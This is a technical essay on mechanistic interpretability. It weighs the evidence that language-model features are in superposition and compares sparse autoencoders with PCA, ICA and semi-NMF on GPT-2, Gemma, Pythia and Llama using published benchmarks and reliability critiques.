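Composition is a more serious problem for the evidence for superposition. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six units can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. If the network is described with nine units instead, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active at a time. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine units, as with the double bars in Hoyer's images, and each of the nine has a clear and distinct description.

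But the nine directions span only five dimensions, and a rotated basis of six features explains them completely. The same could happen on a larger scale. 768 features can form 294,528 pairs, three times the number of units in the largest of the GPT-2 SAEs. So a dictionary can have many interpretable units even if the features they combine are not in superposition.

Leask and colleagues looked for composition in real SAEs by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. The meta-SAE often split a unit into meaningful parts. For example, it split "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled units in smaller SAEs.

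Composite units could also count as novel in the stitching test. A unit that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, which is below the 0.7 threshold. But if the smaller SAE already represented all three directions well, adding the unit would represent them twice and increase the error. Novel units reduced the error on average, so at least some of them probably supply information that the smaller SAE lacked.

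Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct set of features exists, and they advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task. The argument against PCA and ICA requires only that the number of features, n, exceed d even after we break composed units into their parts. The size of an SAE cannot establish that.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may not be single directions. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which a cluster of GPT-2 SAE units reconstructs the activations for the weekday names as a cycle. We could count these as seven features, one for each day, or as a single two-dimensional feature for the day of the week.

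If the feature is a circle, the number of units reflects how finely the SAE divides it. With one active unit at a time, seven evenly spaced directions leave up to 19 per cent of a point's squared length unexplained, and seventy leave at most 0.2 per cent. An SAE with spare units can therefore reduce its reconstruction error by dividing the circle further, even though the circle occupies only two dimensions.

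If we allow such features, we should count their dimensions instead of the features themselves. A layer is then in superposition if the dimensions of its features add up to more than d, which is still possible. A circle adds two to that total however many units an SAE uses to represent it, so the number of units is again an unreliable measure of the total.

### Telling the two apart in a given layer

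The two explanations lead to different predictions about dictionaries with exactly d directions. If the layer has a rotated basis of sparse features, some dictionary of d directions can rebuild every activation vector using only a few directions at a time. Suppose instead that the layer has 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, and ten are active. The chance that all ten are among the 512 features chosen for a dictionary is about one in a billion. Nearly every input therefore has an active feature that the dictionary omits, and interference from that feature makes most or all of the 512 scores non-zero.

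A researcher could therefore fit the best sparse code with d directions, allowing positive and negative coefficients, and compare how many directions it uses per input with how many a larger dictionary needs for equally good reconstruction. Composed units would reduce that number only modestly, by half if they combined pairs, whereas superposition would reduce it from hundreds to about ten. Real activations contain noise, so the comparison needs a measure that tolerates small non-zero values, like that of Deng and colleagues. It also needs synthetic data with d known features, to check that the fitting method can find a rotated basis, and an untrained copy of the network, to show how much of the result comes from the tokens and the architecture.

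ICA provides a second check, because its scores are generally dependent when features are in superposition. Independent scores would be strong evidence for a rotated basis, but dependent scores would be less conclusive, because real features are often correlated even without superposition.

The most direct proof would be a list of more than d properties that vary separately, each with a direction that changes the model's behaviour in the expected way and doesn't reduce to a combination of the others' directions. Miller and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour on a small scale, swapping 12 SAE units for male first names with one another while Gemma solved mathematics problems. The new name appeared in about 62 per cent of the answers, or 75 per cent when they had trained the SAE to keep its directions nearly perpendicular. They had also fine-tuned the model to work with the SAE in place,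 so the swaps are only indirect evidence about the original Gemma. Superposition in the layer they studied would require at least 2,305 directions that meet all the requirements.

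## How do the methods compare on language models, and do recent successes refute the argument?

No one has a complete list of the features in any layer of a language model, so the share of them that PCA, ICA or NMF finds can't be measured directly. The published comparisons instead measure the quality of the components each method returns. In 2023, SAEs did better than PCA and ICA. Since then, semi-NMF and ICA have matched or beaten SAEs on several tests, although neither used more than d directions.

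### SAEs against PCA and ICA in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with two units per dimension on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. At each layer, they scored 150 SAE units and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: PCA, ICA, the layer's own axes and random directions.

Two language models scored each direction. GPT-4 read five passages on which the direction was strongly active and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activity, token by token, on ten more passages, five of them strongly active and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Scores were often low even for SAE units, and the first five in layer 1 ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

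SAE units scored far higher than all four alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. They were about level with ICA at layer 4 and had very little advantage in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later features are harder to describe from the input text alone. ICA was the best of the alternatives, which they attribute to its search for non-Gaussian directions.

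The test conditions put ICA at a disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues used as much data for PCA as for the SAEs, but ICA converged so slowly that they fitted it to only about four million activation vectors. According to Liu and Han, the ICA implementation was also unoptimized and general-purpose.

The more important result for the rank argument is in the appendix, where SAEs with fewer units than dimensions scored about as well as SAEs with more. The advantage over PCA therefore came from searching for sparse directions, not from having more than d of them. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately, but the interpretability score is an average over sampled directions, so it doesn't fall when a method leaves features out.

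Cunningham and colleagues also compared SAEs with PCA by editing the activations of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. They ran the model on sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should continue with "Bob". They also ran it on a second version with a different name, such as "Vanessa", and copied the values of selected SAE units from that run into the original run. They measured how far the edited run's predictions still were from those for the second version.

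At layer 11, copying SAE units brought the predictions within a given distance of the target with fewer units and smaller edits than copying PCA components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit again came from sparsity. With a stronger penalty, however, the predictions stayed further from the target even after many edits, because the SAE did not fully reconstruct the activations. In Pythia-70M, replacing the layer 2 activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. Cunningham and colleagues did not repeat the editing test with ICA.

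### PCA as the benchmark's baseline

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined eight tests of SAE quality and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. It used PCA as its classical baseline. Liu and Han note that *SAEBench* did not systematically evaluate ICA.

Reconstruction alone is a poor test. PCA with all d components reconstructs every activation vector perfectly, but it uses nearly all of them for each vector. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited units could reconstruct every vector from a single active unit and still be useless for understanding the model, so they added tests of what the units represent.

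Researchers later evaluated ICA with sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Sparse probing takes a labelled property, such as whether a news article is about world affairs, and picks the k units whose average activity differs most between articles with and without the property. It then tests how well a linear classifier can detect the property from those k units alone.

TPP trains one classifier for each of several classes, then sets the units most relevant to one class to zero. The score is high if that class's classifier gets much worse and the others barely change.

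When Liu and Han compared PCA and ICA on sparse probing, PCA was consistently less accurate in all three language models they tested. This fits the earlier calculations, in which the directions of greatest variance mixed many features while the least Gaussian directions were closer to single features. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, so SAEs are not an especially high standard for comparison.

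### Getting ICA to converge

Liu and Han returned to ICA because training SAEs takes so much computation and storage. They note that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, took more than 20 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Their preprint, *ICA Lens*, examines how much a researcher can learn about a layer before training an SAE.

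The first obstacle was getting FastICA to converge. It is normally considered to have converged only when further updates no longer change the direction of any component. On one million activation vectors from GPT-2 Small, it met this standard in only 2 of the 12 layers. Liu and Han made three changes to address this.

They first divided each activation vector by its length, because a few tokens have extremely long vectors that can dominate the fit. If x = Wf, then x/|x| = W(f/|x|), so the feature directions don't change and inactive features stay at zero. But all the feature values on a token share a common factor, which makes the features slightly dependent, and the information in the length is lost.

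They also relaxed the stopping rule, accepting a layer if at least 95 per cent of its components had settled by the iteration limit and marking the rest as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, so some layers have fewer than d components.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed before any halving.

| Activation vectors | Original vectors, strict rule | Vectors of length 1, strict rule | Vectors of length 1, relaxed rule |
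|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

With a million vectors, the algorithm converged on 10 layers after the changes, up from 2. But convergence means only that its estimates have stopped changing. It also converged on nine layers with 1,000 vectors, which are far too few to estimate 768 directions reliably. We need a separate test to determine whether the directions mean anything.

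### What the ICA components respond to

Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 settled components from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each component, human annotators labelled the side, positive or negative, that had the strongest score. They read the top examples, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component. They labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence. The other 8 remained unclear.

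One component in GPT-2 seemed to respond to video-game language. It scored 21.5 on "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up", but only 0.2 on a matching sentence about waiting for guests before leaving for dinner. More than half the labels described single words or short phrases. Others described citations, earlier repetitions or the general topic of a text.

A second annotator tested the 127 high-confidence labels with further sentences and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. Liu and Han call both annotators experts but do not name them. The second annotator had seen the first label, which makes agreement more likely. The audit also covered only ICA components, so we don't know how many SAE units or random directions would have received high-confidence labels under the same procedure.

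Some ICA components seem to isolate a feature well. One in GPT-2's first layer responds to the word "after", with scores of about −22.5 in two test sentences. Replacing "after" with "when" in one of them changed the score to −1.0. The component's excess kurtosis is 298, and ICA scores have variance 1. If "after" typically scores about 22.5 in size and accounts for nearly all the kurtosis, a rough estimate is that it makes up one token in 850 and supplies 60 per cent of the variance. In the earlier example of 4,096 evenly spread features in 512 dimensions, each feature supplied only an eighth of the variance along its own direction.

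The rank argument allows for such well-isolated features, as long as others get less than an average share. ICA is likely to find the well-isolated ones first, because their directions are the least Gaussian.

ICA components stand out for their high kurtosis, which also makes them easier to label. For each component, Liu and Han measured how many of the most recent tokens the model needs for the component to respond as it does with the full text. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer tokens, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component that depends on a word or short phrase is easy to recognize from its top examples, while one that depends on a whole paragraph may be just as real but harder to describe. A high share of confident labels therefore partly reflects which kinds of pattern ICA favours.

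### ICA on the benchmark

Liu and Han next ran sparse probing and TPP on two layers of each model, treating the positive and negative sides of every ICA and PCA component as separate units. For a GPT-2 layer with all 768 components, this gives 1,536 one-sided detectors. This split is the same nonlinear step that, as described earlier, lets d axes separate up to 2d opposed features, so the tests measure slightly more than a linear reading of d components.

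In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs in all three models and did better than PCA. It also did better than ITDA, a way of building a dictionary that takes less compute. ICA's smaller dictionary could help when a test allows only a few units, but it was not enough to explain the result. Liu and Han tested Matryoshka SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B using only the first part of their dictionaries, and these did worse than ICA.

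ICA did better than the public SAEs on TPP when the test removed a small or medium number of units. Removing a few ICA units strongly affected the intended class and had comparatively little effect on the others. When the test removed more units, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. We would expect this from the dictionary sizes, because removing 500 of 1,536 one-sided ICA units removes a third of the representation, while removing 500 of an SAE's 16,000 units removes about 3 per cent.

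### How reliable are these tests?

The TPP results need more caution than the probing results. Chanin (2026) examined six of SAEBench's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends that researchers stop using TPP.

He first ran the same tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. When TPP removed 50 units, the average score was 0.094. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083, almost as large as the average score itself, before we could be confident that one was better. For sparse probing with five units, the average accuracy was 0.852, and a difference of 0.012 was enough.

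TPP also seems to measure the wrong thing. Chanin saved copies of several SAEs during training and found that when TPP removed 50 or more units, its score fell as training went on, which would mean the SAEs got worse with more training.

He then trained 35 SAEs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, which has 16,384 known features. TPP scores with ten units removed had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with this match on tasks involving features the SAE could be expected to have learned.

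Chanin tested only SAEs, so TPP may not be equally misleading for ICA. Random noise is also unlikely to explain an advantage that Liu and Han saw in three different models, with scores averaged over layers and datasets. It is much less clear whether a higher TPP score means better directions. Liu and Han acknowledge Chanin's criticism and advise against reading TPP on its own.

Sparse probing is more trustworthy, but its scores can be too close to the maximum to distinguish methods. With 16 units, nearly every SAE that Chanin trained detected single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two methods can therefore do equally well at probing even if one has found the directions much more accurately.

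The test is also lenient towards interference, because the classifier learns its own cutoff. A unit can score well even if it is weakly active on many inputs where the feature is absent. The earlier example with ten active features showed how much difference such a cutoff can make.

A dictionary may score well without learned directions. Chanin cites Korznikov and colleagues' finding that dictionaries with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Matching an SAE on these tests is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a method has recovered superposed features.

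### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

Comparing the directions directly avoids these problems with the benchmarks. For every ICA component, Liu and Han found the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Among the 50 components they had audited in each model, the median cosine similarity to the closest SAE direction was 0.42 to 0.44, and the highest was 0.68 to 0.75.

These similarities are well above chance, because the closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 to a given component. But a similarity of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, so most components are not copies of SAE directions. The least similar components had similarities of 0.08 to 0.10, no better than chance, and for these the closest SAE unit was inactive on the text that activated the component most.

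We can't tell from the overlap which method is right. An ICA component without a close match among the SAE's features might mix several features, or it might be a real feature that the SAE missed or split into parts. Even two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features in a study by Paulo and Belrose, which Chanin cites.

ICA and SAEs behave differently on running text. In a sentence about visiting a bank, one ICA component from GPT-2 stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the SAE units mostly peaked at one token or a short span. A sparsity penalty encourages such narrow units, whereas ICA has to cover the text with far fewer components.

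### Semi-NMF on a layer's neurons

The semi-NMF results come from a different part of the model, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each transformer layer. Shafran and colleagues factorized MLP activations in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into k components, with k between 100 and 400. These MLPs have 3,072, 9,216 and 14,336 neurons, so k was at most 13 per cent of the width in GPT-2 and less than 3 per cent in Llama. In the two larger models, each component could include only 1 per cent of the neurons.

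The dataset was also small. Shafran and colleagues took 20 concepts from a public database of SAE units and had a language model write ten sentences for each, so the components came from 200 sentences, many of which shared a subject.

To measure concept detection, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each component and write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. They then compared how closely activations on the two sets aligned with the component. More than three-quarters of the components aligned better with the fitting sentences, compared with about half expected by chance. Semi-NMF did about as well as large public SAEs on this test, and better than SAEs with 100 units trained on the same 200 sentences. The small SAEs were a weak baseline, however. Shafran and colleagues report that they were difficult to train on so little data, with some settings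 producing units that were active too often and others producing many that were never active.

The second test was steering, which adds a component to the model's activations to see whether its text moves towards the concept. The model continued the words "I think that" with the component added or subtracted at seven strengths. Another language model gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how fluent it was. Shafran and colleagues combined these into a single score that is low if either rating is low, and kept the best setting for each component.

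Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a known concept. The absolute scores were modest. In Llama, semi-NMF averaged between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2, depending on the layer. Human ratings of 50 examples agreed well with the language model's ratings (rank correlation 0.8).

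The test may have favoured semi-NMF, because semi-NMF's components came from sentences written to express clear concepts. The public SAE units were a random sample from dictionaries meant to cover all kinds of text, and many of them may represent things that are hard to express in a short continuation. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA on the grounds that earlier work, including that of Cunningham and colleagues, had found them worse than SAEs in causal tests. But Cunningham and colleagues' causal test included PCA and not ICA.

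The components also give some evidence of how features can share neurons. In GPT-2, the components for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each also had some of its own. In a larger GPT-2 model, amplifying the core raised the next-word scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. Seven components can therefore consist of one general part and seven specific ones, which is another reason not to treat every interpretable component as a separate basic feature.

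Nobody has shown that these results extend to thousands of components. Shafran and colleagues stopped below k = 500 and left larger values to future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but says that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

### Do these results contradict the rank argument?

Recent successes do not refute the rank argument, because it is about recovering all the features, and these tests evaluate only the components a method has already found. If 85 per cent of GPT-2's 768 ICA components have a clear meaning, a researcher gains about 650 useful directions in a layer. The percentage does not measure how many other features have no component. Liu and Han say that standard FastICA returns at most d components and cannot provide the large vocabulary of an SAE. They recommend FastICA for a quick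 first look at a layer, not as a replacement for an SAE.

Good probing results also fit the argument. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a linear method that read a hundred concepts perfectly would use less than 5 per cent of the available R². The benchmark tests common properties such as topic, language and profession, which a layer is likely to represent clearly.

Semi-NMF had an even easier task. As with NMF on a single photograph, few features vary across 200 sentences on 20 subjects.

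The successes might instead cast doubt on the premise that features outnumber dimensions. If GPT-2's layers contained only a rotated basis of 768 sparse features, ICA's components would be interpretable because it had found all the features. Most scores on any one token should then be close to the value they take when their feature is absent, which is −0.1 for an on-off feature that is active on one per cent of tokens.

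For their test sentences, Liu and Han rank a component's score by size among the scores of all components at the same token, which allows a rough check. The video-game component scored −0.33 and ranked 471st in one sentence, and scored 0.16 and ranked 634th in another. Hundreds of components were thus weakly active at once, as we would expect if each score contained interference from many features. This is only slight evidence for superposition, since it comes from a few sentences, and noise or features that are active on many tokens could have the same effect.

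To contradict the argument, a fixed linear formula would have to recover more than d independently varying features from at most d scores. Suppose someone linearly recovered 1,000 uncorrelated properties of the text from GPT-2's 768 ICA scores, with an average R² of 0.9 on new data. The R² values would add up to 900, but the limit is 768. Because the limit is a theorem, we should first suspect that the properties were correlated or that the measurement was wrong. Detecting all 1,000 properties with a cutoff for each would not contradict the limit, because a cutoff is nonlinear.
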